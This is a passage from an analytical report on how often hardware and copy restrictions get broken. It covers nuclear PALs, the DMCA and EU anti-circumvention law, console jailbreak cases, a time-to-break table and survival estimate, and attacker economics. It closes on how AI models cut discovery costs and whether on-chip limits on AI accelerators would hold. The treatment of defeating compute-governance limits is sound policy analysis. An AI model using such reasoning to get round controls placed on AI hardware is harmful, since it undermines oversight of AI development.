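Secrecy makes the lack of public reports harder to interpret, since a government that had learned to defeat a rival's locks would not announce it. Officials may also not know about their own side's failures. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that even presidents and defence secretaries often did not know how great the dangers were. Knowledge of the Sandia engineer's success against the first coded switch stayed within the weapons programme for decades.

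The United States introduced its locks unevenly, which gives some idea of how much they contributed. Some weapons in Europe had no PAL in 1974, and Minuteman crews needed no outside code until 1977, yet there is no known case of anyone detonating or launching an American weapon without authority, even in those years. Guards, personnel screening and the rule that nobody handles a weapon alone must account for much of that. The Soviet Union chose to rely on such measures. According to Bellovin, it declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 because it preferred to have people watching other people.

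There is no public record of anyone who held a PAL-protected weapon, had time to work on it and tried to get past the code. The fact that no PAL is known to have been defeated is therefore good evidence that the combination of locks, guards and small numbers of weapons works, but weak evidence that the lock would hold on its own.

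## Law as support for breakable restrictions

A permissive action link only has to hold until guards arrive. Film studios and console makers have no guards to stop people from breaking their restrictions, so they asked legislators for help. In December 1996, governments adopted two copyright treaties under the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, one protecting authors and the other protecting performers and record producers. Both treaties rest on the idea that where a technical protection can be broken, the law should forbid breaking it. Article 11 of the authors' treaty (WIPO, 1996) requires "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention.

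Neither treaty mentions tools for breaking restrictions, but the United States and the European Union banned those too. They did so because one expert can write a program that lets millions of people break a restriction they couldn't break themselves, and it is easier for a court to stop the person selling the program than everyone using it.

### The act and the tools

Congress carried out the treaties in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its section 1201 distinguishes between access controls, which keep people from reading or running a work, and copy controls, which keep them from reproducing it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives an example of circumventing an access control: decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device. Doing so is illegal even if the person never makes an illegal copy. Getting round a copy control is not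 illegal in itself, though the copying that follows may infringe copyright.

Section 1201 forbids making, importing or supplying tools for defeating either kind of control. A product qualifies if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention.

Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, an access control is "effective" if people ordinarily need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work, so even a weak lock can qualify.

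Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. A court could therefore order someone who sold 10,000 modchips to pay between $2 million and $25 million without proof of the console maker's losses. Wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime. The maximum penalties for a first offence are five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both double for later offences.

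In one case Congress required the restriction itself. From 2000, new VHS recorders for consumers had to respond to a copy-control signal on the tape. Makers of other electronics do not have to design their products to respond to any particular protection measure.

### Permission every three years

Section 1201 has permanent exceptions for activities such as making programs work together, encryption research, security testing and U.S. government intelligence work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. The temporary exemptions cover only the act of circumvention (U.S. Copyright Office, 2021), so an owner may be allowed to break a lock without anyone being allowed to sell the tool for it.

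The exemptions in force in December 2026 come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Owners may jailbreak phones, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers, but not consoles. Console owners may circumvent protection only to repair the optical drive, and must restore the protection afterwards, according to Hawking (2026) in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*. IP Update reported that the 2024 round added exemptions for repairing retail food-preparation equipment and for reading vehicle data. The round added none for AI research, according to MLex's *US Copyright Office concludes ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research*.

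In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed in October 2026 to renew all but one of the existing exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It left out the exemption for repairing medical devices, which opponents had contested, so supporters have to make their case again. In September, a federal appeals court had ruled that such repair is fair use, which copyright law allows without permission (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*). The office is considering that exemption along with nine other classes of new or expanded exemptions. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

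The House of Representatives also passed a bill in June to reorganise the Copyright Office. Mullin (2026) opposed the bill in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*.

### Article 6 of the European directive

The European Union's 2001 copyright directive takes a similar approach in Article 6. It bans circumventing copy controls as well as access controls, but only when people know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. It also bans circumvention tools, including possessing them for commercial purposes. Rather than relying on a three-yearly round of exemptions, the EU system is that rights holders are supposed to give people a way to use certain copyright exceptions despite the lock, and governments have to step in if they don't.

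In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice added a proportionality test. National courts must consider whether a less restrictive lock would have protected the games equally well, and what people use the circumvention devices for. Ordinary computer programs come under a separate directive with weaker protection. It targets the commercial supply of tools whose sole intended purpose is circumvention, but does not ban owners from circumventing the protection themselves.

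### DeCSS, garage doors and toner

The first major American test came in January 2000, about three months after DeCSS appeared. In *Universal v. Reimerdes*, eight film studios sued people who had posted the program, including Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. The defence argued that a lock with a 40-bit key was too weak to be "effective". The judge replied that the law would then protect only locks that nobody could break. He barred Corley from posting DeCSS or deliberately linking to copies of it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. DeCSS remained easy to find, and Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Johansen twice.

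Companies then tried to use section 1201 to protect restrictions that had little to do with copying. Chamberlain made garage-door openers whose remote controls changed their code with every use, and Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the same doors. Chamberlain argued that Skylink's remote gained unauthorised access to the copyrighted program inside the opener. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, ruled for Skylink. The court held that section 1201 required a reasonable link between the access and copyright infringement, and people did not infringe copyright by opening their own garages.

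Two months later the Sixth Circuit ruled against Lexmark in its case over Static Control's toner chips. Lexmark's check stopped people from using the printer with unapproved cartridges, but any buyer could read the printer's program from its memory, so the check did not control access to the program. By then, a lower court's order had kept Static Control from selling the chips for about 20 months.

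In 2010 the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the Federal Circuit and held that section 1201 does not require a link to infringement. American courts have not resolved the conflict.

### Suing and prosecuting the people behind the tools

Sony sued George Hotz in January 2011, days after he published the PlayStation 3's root key. A judge ordered him to stop distributing it, but by then other people had copies. The two sides settled within three months. Hotz admitted nothing and accepted a permanent injunction against further work of this kind on Sony's products.

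Prosecutors treated commercial sellers more harshly. Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic, ran websites that sold Team Xecuter's modchips. After his arrest in 2020, he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to trafficking in circumvention devices. In February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. Bowser agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution, in addition to a $10 million civil settlement reported in Hypebeast's *Gary Bowser Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison Over Nintendo Hack*.

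The government had asked for a five-year prison sentence for Bowser, partly to warn others, according to TorrentFreak (2022). His lawyers said he had not run the operation and that others had made most of the money. He was the only one of the three people charged to be convicted, and he left prison early in 2023 still owing millions (Dark Reading's *Gary Bowser, Former Nintendo Hacker, Released From Prison* (2023)). The case removed a major seller but did not stop hobbyists from publishing their own modchip design.

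Nintendo has kept suing sellers. In September 2025 Ryan Daly, who sold the Mig Switch, a cartridge that runs copied Switch games, accepted a $2 million judgment after representing himself in court, according to Tom's Hardware. A year later Nintendo won a Dutch case over the same product (GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo wins legal battle against Mig Switch cards in the Netherlands*). In Canada, a court awarded C$12.7 million against a company that sold game copiers, according to Smart & Biggar. Most of that was damages of C$20,000 for each of 585 games, whereas damages under section 1201 are based on the number of acts and devices.

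Nintendo's $4.5 million judgment against James Williams in September 2026 shows how much ordinary copyright law can do on its own. Nintendo accused Williams of running or promoting online shops for copied Switch games. He never answered the lawsuit, so no trial tested the allegations. Gamereactor's *A Permanent Injunction Follows Nintendo's $4.5 Million Judgment* (2026) reports that Nintendo received the maximum copyright damages, $150,000 for each of 30 games.

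### Private users

Someone who modifies one console at home breaks the same American law, section 1201, as someone who offers the service to strangers, but is much less likely to end up in court. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg found 34 recent lawsuits that used the law's ban on the act of circumvention. Only 12 came close to the ban's original purpose. Eight of those concerned expensive engineering software, and six of the eight came from one company. All 12 also claimed copyright infringement, so the plaintiffs could have sued without section 1201. Weinberg's count does not cover suits based only on the ban on circumvention tools, the part of the law that matters most to console makers.

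By contrast, 96 organisations and individuals took part in the 2024 exemption round and filed more than 1,000 pages. Weinberg concludes that Congress should consider abolishing the ban on the act of circumvention, or limiting it to cases that involve infringement.

Companies can sue users in large numbers, as DirecTV did in the early 2000s. It used lists of customers taken from sellers of smart-card equipment to send about 170,000 letters demanding money, and it filed some 24,000 lawsuits, mainly under laws on intercepting communications. Some recipients said they had bought the equipment for lawful purposes, and in 2004 DirecTV agreed to stop suing people merely for owning it. Hawking expects console makers to face a similar difficulty if AI tools let ordinary owners find their own jailbreaks, because there would no longer be a small group to sue.

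### Researchers

Fear of section 1201 kept some researchers quiet, including Niels Ferguson, who withheld his attack on HDCP in 2001. That April, Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues withdrew a paper on music watermarks after a recording-industry lawyer warned that publishing it could lead to legal action. They presented it in August, after going to court. In July, federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer at Elcomsoft, after he spoke at DEF CON about a program the company sold that removed protection from electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Sklyarov, and a jury acquitted Elcomsoft.

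The permanent exceptions are narrow. A researcher studying encryption must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court can consider the researcher's training and whether publishing the results spread knowledge or helped infringers. Someone testing a computer's security needs authorisation from its owner or operator. A temporary exemption for good-faith security research has allowed more research since 2016, though it covers only the act of circumvention.

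Researchers have since published attacks on the Switch, SGX and the Xbox One under their own names, so the fear is far from universal, but nobody can count the projects that people abandoned or never started. Criticism continues in newer areas. Stoltz (2026) argues in *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* that lawsuits over automated collection of web pages threaten research that depends on it.

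Staying silent about the weakness also did little to protect HDCP. Crosby and colleagues published the same weakness, and an attacker could have found it too and exploited it in secret.

### Discovery and distribution

There is little evidence that the law delayed first public breaks. Most of the lawsuits came after someone had already published or sold a method. Jailbreaking a phone has been legal in the United States since 2010, while jailbreaking a console has remained illegal. Yet public iPhone jailbreaks became rarer as PlayStation 5 jailbreaks became more frequent. The Xbox One was covered by the same law as the PlayStation 5, but its boot ROM remained secure for more than a decade. Engineering and demand explain these differences better than the law does.

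The law had more effect on sales. The American company 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until courts ordered it to stop in 2004. It closed that summer. People could still download free programs, but mainstream companies stayed out of the market. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures*, which gives the rights holders' case, argues that a general exception for tools would undo the rule, because a tool sold for lawful copying would work just as well for piracy.

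Sellers could stay in business for years by moving abroad. SlySoft was selling AACS decryption software from Antigua in 2007 and did not close until 2016, two years after a local court convicted its owner. Some of its developers soon offered the program again under a new name.

### Limits on computation

Section 1201 protects a lock only if it guards a copyrighted work, and a limit on how fast a chip may calculate usually does not guard one. The chip's holder may be using its own programs and data.

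In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results. The suit concerned SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs out of those results. According to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*, the judge held that section 1201 does not cover SearchGuard where the results behind it contain no copyrighted content. Google could still amend its claims about licensed images and similar material.

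Another judge let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi continue because some of the results contained copyrighted posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) notes that the judge declined to decide whether section 1201 requires a link to infringement.

A chip maker has a better argument under section 1201 if bypassing its limit means decrypting or altering firmware, because firmware is a copyrighted program. The Ninth Circuit's rule would help the maker, while *Chamberlain* and *Lexmark* would help the defendant. Someone who defeats the limit by changing a resistor may never touch the firmware. A maker that owns the copyright can also permit a bypass, so section 1201 would be a poor way for a government to enforce a limit that the maker wanted to remove.

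A sales contract can forbid tampering, but it binds only those who agreed to it, and a chip may change hands several times. Lexmark tried to enforce its limits on reusing toner cartridges through patent law instead, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that its patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge. A cloud company that rents out computing time keeps the chips, so it can cut off a customer who breaks the terms.

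Export control applies more directly to the hardware. A government can require a working limit on the hardware as a condition of the export licence. Under American law, wilfully breaking such a condition is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and the rules can still apply when a chip's first buyer resells it abroad. Sanctions can freeze violators' assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, without proof that a copyrighted work was involved.

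### Attackers whose governments approve

Courts can enforce a judgment only when the defendant or his assets are within reach. American prosecutors charged Max Louarn of France and Yuanning Chen of Shenzhen, China, along with Bowser, but had neither man in custody when Bowser was sentenced. Louarn was arrested in Tanzania in 2020, but Nintendo Wire reports that a court there found the arrest illegal and that he returned to France, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. In an interview described by Nintendo Life (2022), he denied involvement. The charges still affected him, because his foreign bank accounts were frozen.

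China has joined the WIPO treaties and bans circumvention in its own copyright law. But the treaties oblige it to protect authors and other rights holders, not the United States' export policy. A government that wants the limits on imported chips removed can decline to prosecute or extradite the people who remove them. It can also authorise its own agencies to remove them, just as section 1201 exempts American intelligence agencies and their contractors.

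Sanctions may still deter a company that needs American suppliers, customers or banks. They are much less likely to deter a state laboratory, which can work in secret and does not need to sell anything.

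## Time to break and attackers' incentives

Lawsuits rarely delayed the first public break, so how long a restriction lasted depended mostly on its engineering and on how much somebody wanted to get past it. The argument from precedent rests on two claims about this record, that somebody breaks almost every restriction on hardware that owners possess and that the break then spreads easily.

In the table below, a restriction's first public break is the first time someone publicly defeated any one of its purposes. For the Xbox 360, this is when drive firmware first let owners play copied games, although hackers took longer to run their own code. A dagger (†) marks a date that depends on the source or on what counts as a break.

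| Restriction | Release | First public break | Easy or mass use | Type of break | Main attackers | Defender's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD) | About 1996 | October 1999 | Same month | Class | Hobbyists, some wanting a Linux player | New system for later discs |
| DirecTV HU card | 1999 | By January 2001 | By January 2001 | Class, with work on each card | Commercial pirates | New cards from 2002 |
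| HDCP 1 | February 2000 | 2001† | Before 2010 | Class | Researchers | HDCP 2 |
| Xbox | Late 2001 | After 4 months | 2002 | Per device, then class | Linux group, modchip sellers | New boot code, blacklists |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | May 2006† | May 2006 | Per device | People copying games | Bans, new drive firmware |
| AACS | 2006 | Within a year | 2007 | Class | Hobbyists, then a company | New keys on new discs |
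| Wii | Late 2006 | After 1 month | 2007 | Per device, then class | Modchip sellers, homebrew hackers | Updates, corrected boot code |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010† | August 2010 | Class | Hobbyists, dongle sellers | Updates, lawsuit |
| iPhone | June 2007 | Within weeks† | 2007 | Class | Hobbyists | Updates |
| Apple A5 boot ROM | March 2011 | September 2019 | 2019 | Class, phone in hand | One researcher | Corrected later chips |
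| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015† | 2016 or later | Class, old firmware | Hobbyists | Updates |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | July 2024† | None | Per device at boot level | Hobbyists, one researcher | Updates, later chips |
| Intel SGX | 2015 | August 2018 | None | Class, unpatched machines | Academics | Updates, new keys |
| AACS 2 | 2015 | Late 2022† | Not dated | Class | Academics | Not known |
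| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 2018 | Class; later models per device | Hobbyists, modchip sellers | Corrected chips |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | 2022 | September 2026 | Class, old firmware | Hobbyists | Frequent updates |
| Nvidia mining limiter | February 2021 | March 2021 | August 2021, partial | Class | Makers of mining software | Revised cards |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 | Class, old firmware | One hacker with an AI agent | Update within weeks |
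| Deere service software | Not dated | By March 2017 | By March 2017 | Class | Farmers, software sellers | Better official tools |
| Permissive action links | 1960s | None known | None | None known | None known | Stronger designs |

Some times in the table depend on the source or on what counts as a break. HDCP lasted until 2010 if only a working master key counts. Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project gave the iPhone's time as one month in a 2007 slide and as 11 days in the version he updated for *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010). For the PlayStation 3, the table uses Hotz's attack on the hypervisor, but GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* gives the console four years because it counts to the December 2010 talk. The hacking group fail0verflow showed Linux running on a PlayStation 4 at the end of 2015, but Chen still counted that console as uncracked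 in 2019. The Xbox One's date is for the first decrypted games, about a year and a half before the Bliss talk. For AACS 2, the table uses the date of SGX.Fail, which reported extracting its keys about a year before Batori demonstrated the full break.

Based on these dates, the first premise holds for every commercial product in the table. Most of the breaks were class breaks, which supports the second premise. But several recent breaks work only on devices whose owners haven't installed updates, so they spread easily for a while and then stop.

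### Why an average misleads

The 18 breaks for which both dates are known took a little over two and a half years on average, and more than half of them took two years or less. Neither figure is a good forecast of how long a new restriction will last.

An average time to break leaves out devices that are still unbroken. Steil's 2007 slide gave times for ten hacked devices, with an average of about five months. It listed the PlayStation 3 as "not yet", though that console had already lasted 13 months, longer than any of the ten, and would last about two more years. Statisticians call such a case a censored observation, because the researcher knows only that the device lasted at least 13 months.

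People also write more about restrictions that failed. Hackers give conference talks about the locks they open and have little to present about the ones nobody opened. Chen's 2019 abstract stated that every console since the first Atari had been designed more or less to prevent piracy, and that people had modified every one to allow it. But sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console*, a history of console security, explains that the Atari 2600 had no mechanism for checking a cartridge, so counting it as a broken restriction overstates how often restrictions failed.

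Secret breaks make restrictions seem to have lasted longer than they did. Specialists opened Sky's later smart cards without telling anyone, and SGX.Fail warned that nobody could know whether anyone had already used its attack on the Secret Network.

Finally, a restriction can't fail until somebody attacks it. Steil thought the GameCube's security was rather weak, yet it lasted 12 months because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox, released at about the same time. Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM more than 12 years after its release but only about two years after he started. The longer figure mattered to Microsoft, but the shorter one is more useful for predicting how the same design would hold up against a determined attacker from its first day on sale.

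### A survival estimate for eight boot ROMs

The Kaplan–Meier method can include unbroken devices in the estimate, just as medical researchers use it to include patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Each time a device breaks, the method multiplies the estimated share of survivors by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of devices, including that one, that reached the same age unbroken and under observation.

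Attackers have publicly broken five of the eight boot ROM designs in this illustrative sample: those of the Apple A4, A5 and A12, the Tegra X1 and the original Xbox One. The other three are censored, meaning that only a minimum time to break is known. No one has published a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A14, now about six years old. The Xbox One S was nine and a half years old when KitGuru reported that the Bliss exploit did not affect it. The PlayStation 4 is more than 12 years old, and sergioprado.blog found no widely documented public break of its hardware root of trust. The Apple chips from the A5 to the A11 count as one design because a single discovery exposed them all.

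| Age at break | Designs still observed | Design broken | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | Apple A4 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 3 years | 7 | Tegra X1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 7¾ years | 5 | Apple A12 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 8½ years | 4 | Apple A5 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |
| 12 years | 2 | Xbox One | 45% × 1/2 = 22.5% |

A boot ROM has an estimated 60% chance of lasting eight years. An estimate based only on the five broken designs would be 40%, since two of them lasted that long.

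Eight hand-picked designs are far too few for a reliable forecast. The method also assumes that the unbroken designs face the same risk as the others. If hackers have ignored the Xbox One S, its nine and a half years without a break are weak evidence of its strength, and 60% is too high.

### The Linux hypothesis

Steil explains the differences by arguing that skilled hackers mostly want to run Linux or homebrew, and attack devices that won't let them. His table lists one of those aims for every dated hack up to 2007. Copied games followed as a side effect. The exception was the PlayStation 3, which had a Linux option and which nobody had hacked. Hotz reached its hypervisor four months after Sony left that option out of the slim model. Steil wrote in 2010 that the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept the option.

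The order of events fits his account, and fail0verflow said the removal of Linux was its motive. Bushing and colleagues' comparison of consoles also counts against a purely technical explanation, because the PlayStation 3 lasted much longer than the Xbox 360 even though it lacked the Xbox's memory encryption and its fuses to prevent downgrading.

Readers who commented on *Playstation 3 Hacking* disputed its account of the hackers' motives. Some pointed out that sellers charged $150 for a dongle used mainly to play copied games. One doubted that anyone could have found the flaw and started selling a product within four months of Sony removing Linux from older consoles. (The slim model had already been on sale for 11 months by then.) Others objected that Steil had left out the hack of the Xbox 360's drive firmware. A reply, apparently from his co-speaker Felix Domke, agreed that the people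 behind that hack wanted copied games, but said it was separate from running homebrew. The claim that piracy was only a side effect therefore depends partly on which breaks the table includes.

Attackers broke earlier consoles without help from Linux users. Sergioprado.blog reports that dozens of modchip designs for playing copied and imported games appeared within a year of the first PlayStation's launch. Sony supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil argued in 2005 that this had delayed attackers by keeping open-source programmers from joining them. But his later table has only a question mark for the PlayStation 2's time to break, and modchips still defeated the console's disc check.

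The consoles of 2013 are a better test of Steil's prediction because he made it before they existed. Neither the PlayStation 4 nor the Xbox One offered Linux or homebrew at launch. If shutting out hobbyists were enough to get a console broken within a year or so, both should have been broken by early 2015. The PlayStation 4 took about two years to break. The Xbox One had no public break before Microsoft opened its developer mode in 2016, and it remained unbroken for eight more years.

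Those eight years don't show whether official access delays a break either. Developer mode, the PC versions of the console's games and its protection against physical attack could each explain the delay, and no otherwise similar console lacked just one of them. Official access probably does leave fewer skilled volunteers trying to break a console, but three consoles are too few to show how much longer the restrictions last as a result.

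### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants to make money has a simpler reason to start. As before, *F* is the cost of finding an attack and *c* the cost of applying it to each of *N* devices. If each device brings a benefit of *b*, the attack pays when

*N*(*b* − *c*) > *F*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a class break costs $1 million to discover and nothing to apply, and that each user saves $60 by copying one game. The savings cover the discovery cost once the attack reaches about 16,700 consoles (1,000,000 / 60). Bushing and colleagues put sales of the Xbox 360 at over 40 million by 2010, so one owner in 2,400 would be enough. If better engineering raised the discovery cost to $10 million, the attacker would still need only one owner in 240.

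Now suppose that each console needs $150 of parts and labour. For someone who wants a single $60 game, the attack loses $90 per console, and reaching more consoles increases the loss. For someone who would copy ten games worth $600 in total, the attack gains $450 per console and breaks even after about 2,200 consoles.

Microsoft's ten-game target for the Xbox One applied to *c*. Once *c* exceeds *b*, the attack isn't worthwhile on any number of consoles, even if somebody publishes the discovery for free. Attackers can offset a higher *F*, however, by spreading it over more devices if the product is popular enough.

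Updates reduce *N*, because only the devices an attacker reaches before the fix count, but *N* can still be large. In 2016 a 19-year-old Bulgarian hacker called Voksi used a demo of *Doom* to get round Denuvo, a protection system for PC games. Business Insider's *Hackers are playing a cat and mouse game* reports his claim that more than 650,000 people used the method before the company blocked it.

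The model also has to include the chance that an attack fails. A commenter on Steil's post argued that companies rarely fund original hacks because finding a flaw takes luck as well as money. If *p* is the chance of success, the condition becomes *pN*(*b* − *c*) > *F*. With a 10% chance, the class break in the example needs about 167,000 consoles instead of 16,700.

Hobbyists fit the model badly. Gaasedelen spent two years on a console that Microsoft no longer made, and the million users of the Wii's Homebrew Channel paid nothing for it. Volunteers in effect donate *F* because the work interests them or builds their reputation. Companies can then sell products based on the result without paying for the discovery. According to Steil, this was the usual order of events before the PlayStation 3 dongle.

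### What twelve weeks were worth to game publishers

The best available measurement of what delay is worth comes from Denuvo, because crackers broke it much faster in some games than in others. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could mislead if crackers went for the most popular titles first, because cracked games might then sell well in spite of piracy. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted a fast crack. Price and user ratings did not, according to heise online's *Games*, and neither did popularity or genre, according to TechSpot. He treated the timing of cracks as effectively random and compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games not yet cracked.

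A game cracked soon after launch lost about 20% of its total revenue. The loss was smaller for games whose protection lasted longer, and close to zero after 12 weeks, because most games had earned nearly all their revenue by then. Across the sample, protection was worth an average of 15% of revenue, with a median of 20%. For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, an immediate crack would cost about $10 million.

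All 86 games used Denuvo, so the comparison can't show how many customers refused to buy them because of it. Eighty-six games may also be too few to detect a weak preference among crackers. But the estimate is consistent with the behavior of several large publishers, which TechSpot notes remove Denuvo some months after launch. Velasco's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* reports that the study advises switching it off after 12 weeks.

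A game whose protection lasted three months would count as a quick failure in the table of breaks, but its publisher would have received almost the full benefit. So even if the first premise is true, it doesn't show that a restriction was useless.

In 2026 even three months became hard to achieve. Pirates began using a hypervisor to get around Denuvo from outside the game, and TechSpot reported bypasses of *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours of release. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, said it was working on a countermeasure. The bypass is free, but Tom's Hardware warned that users had to disable almost every low-level security feature in Windows. In the model, that risk is part of *c*, and it may keep some people paying for the game.

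### AI and the cost of discovery

AI models are lowering *F*. The clearest evidence from outside consoles and phones concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica among HAWK's designers. They had entered the scheme in an American competition for new standards, and experts had examined it for two years.

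In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its Mythos Preview model had found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. It cuts the work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, though much weaker than their designers intended.

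Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. Cryptography Engineering (2026) judged the HAWK and AES results very different in quality. The HAWK attack was also easier to check, because it either recovers the key or doesn't. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident about it. Attacks on restricted devices are usually also easy to check, since unapproved software either runs or doesn't. An AI agent can therefore test its own ideas without waiting for an expert, as Codex did on the Switch 2.

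Few of the breaks in the table involved flaws in standard cryptography, so HAWK matters here mainly as evidence of the price of expert work. Attackers more often exploited programming errors, which AI affects more directly. Anthropic reports that the same model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried, including widely used cryptographic libraries. Calif's iPhone work and Hajhamid's two weeks on the Switch 2 show that this ability extends to locked devices. The evidence for the PlayStation 5 is weaker. Hawking suspected that AI coding assistants explained the faster jailbreaks, but acknowledged that nobody could know without asking the hackers.

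Suppose AI cuts the hypothetical discovery cost from $1 million to $100,000. The class break then pays for itself after about 1,700 consoles instead of 16,700, so products with few users become worth attacking. Hackers may also turn to the kind of device they used to neglect, such as the GameCube. A per-device attack that costs more than it gains still loses money, because cheaper discovery doesn't reduce the cost of soldering and parts.

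Manufacturers can use the same models to search a chip's boot ROM for errors before production. The HAWK attack also came before anyone had deployed the scheme. Once chips are in customers' hands, the maker can still find flaws in the boot ROM but cannot remove them.

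## How far the record carries over to AI accelerators

The third premise of the argument from precedent is that holders of AI chips would have at least as much skill and motive as the people who broke earlier restrictions. Whether this is true depends on the holder. An American cloud company, a reseller in a third country and a Chinese state laboratory might all own the same chip but differ in skill and motive.

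O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three settings. In the minimally adversarial setting, holders spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid being caught. In the covertly adversarial setting, they spend a lot but still hide what they do. In the openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care who finds out. Console hackers don't fit any of these settings, because they had small budgets and announced their results at conferences.

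### The precedents behind the proposals

Supporters of limits on AI chips rarely promise that a limit will last a specific number of years. O'Gara and colleagues cite two precedents for operating licences: secure boot and Intel On Demand, a system that makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a chip. Intel's product shows that a manufacturer can build and sell such a check, but not that the check would withstand attacks by a hostile state. O'Gara and colleagues warn that designers made today's security components for other threats, and that attackers would have more reason to target those components if they enforced licences. They also cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency designed it in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls, and few adopted it, partly because of privacy concerns and technical weaknesses.

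*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the chip's keys and can also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. The design builds on confidential computing and is meant to withstand tampering by states. Petrie and colleagues say that reaching this standard could take several years, and that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and might rely on locks, seals and cameras. They expect people to find occasional flaws even in later versions, and would use inspections, whistleblower rewards and ordinary espionage to catch anyone exploiting them.

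Ansari treats Intel's enclaves as a warning and takes the standard for success from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. One proposal would spread 10,000 small licence checks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each check once designers add the defences against glitching and power measurement that smartcards and payment terminals needed.

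### The copy-protection comparison at its strongest

A film pirate looks for the player that protects its keys worst, and a buyer of AI chips can likewise look for the chip with the weakest restrictions. Rohlf argues that a limit gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs. That may mean using older chips or chips made in China. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. Manufacturers would be selling unrestricted chips for much of that time.

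The comparison also applies to what the chips produce. A trained AI model is a file that others can copy as easily as a decrypted film, and limits on the chips used to train it cannot remove copies that already exist.

The comparison is weakest for training a model. One compromised player is enough to copy a film, but O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a leading model is more than 100,000 H100s, and an attacker may have to defeat the limit on a large share of them. Limits on interconnection are an exception. If a rule keeps two clusters separate, an attacker could pass training results between them by compromising only a few chips, which makes the rule much closer to copy protection.

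### Bills in Congress and Nvidia's software

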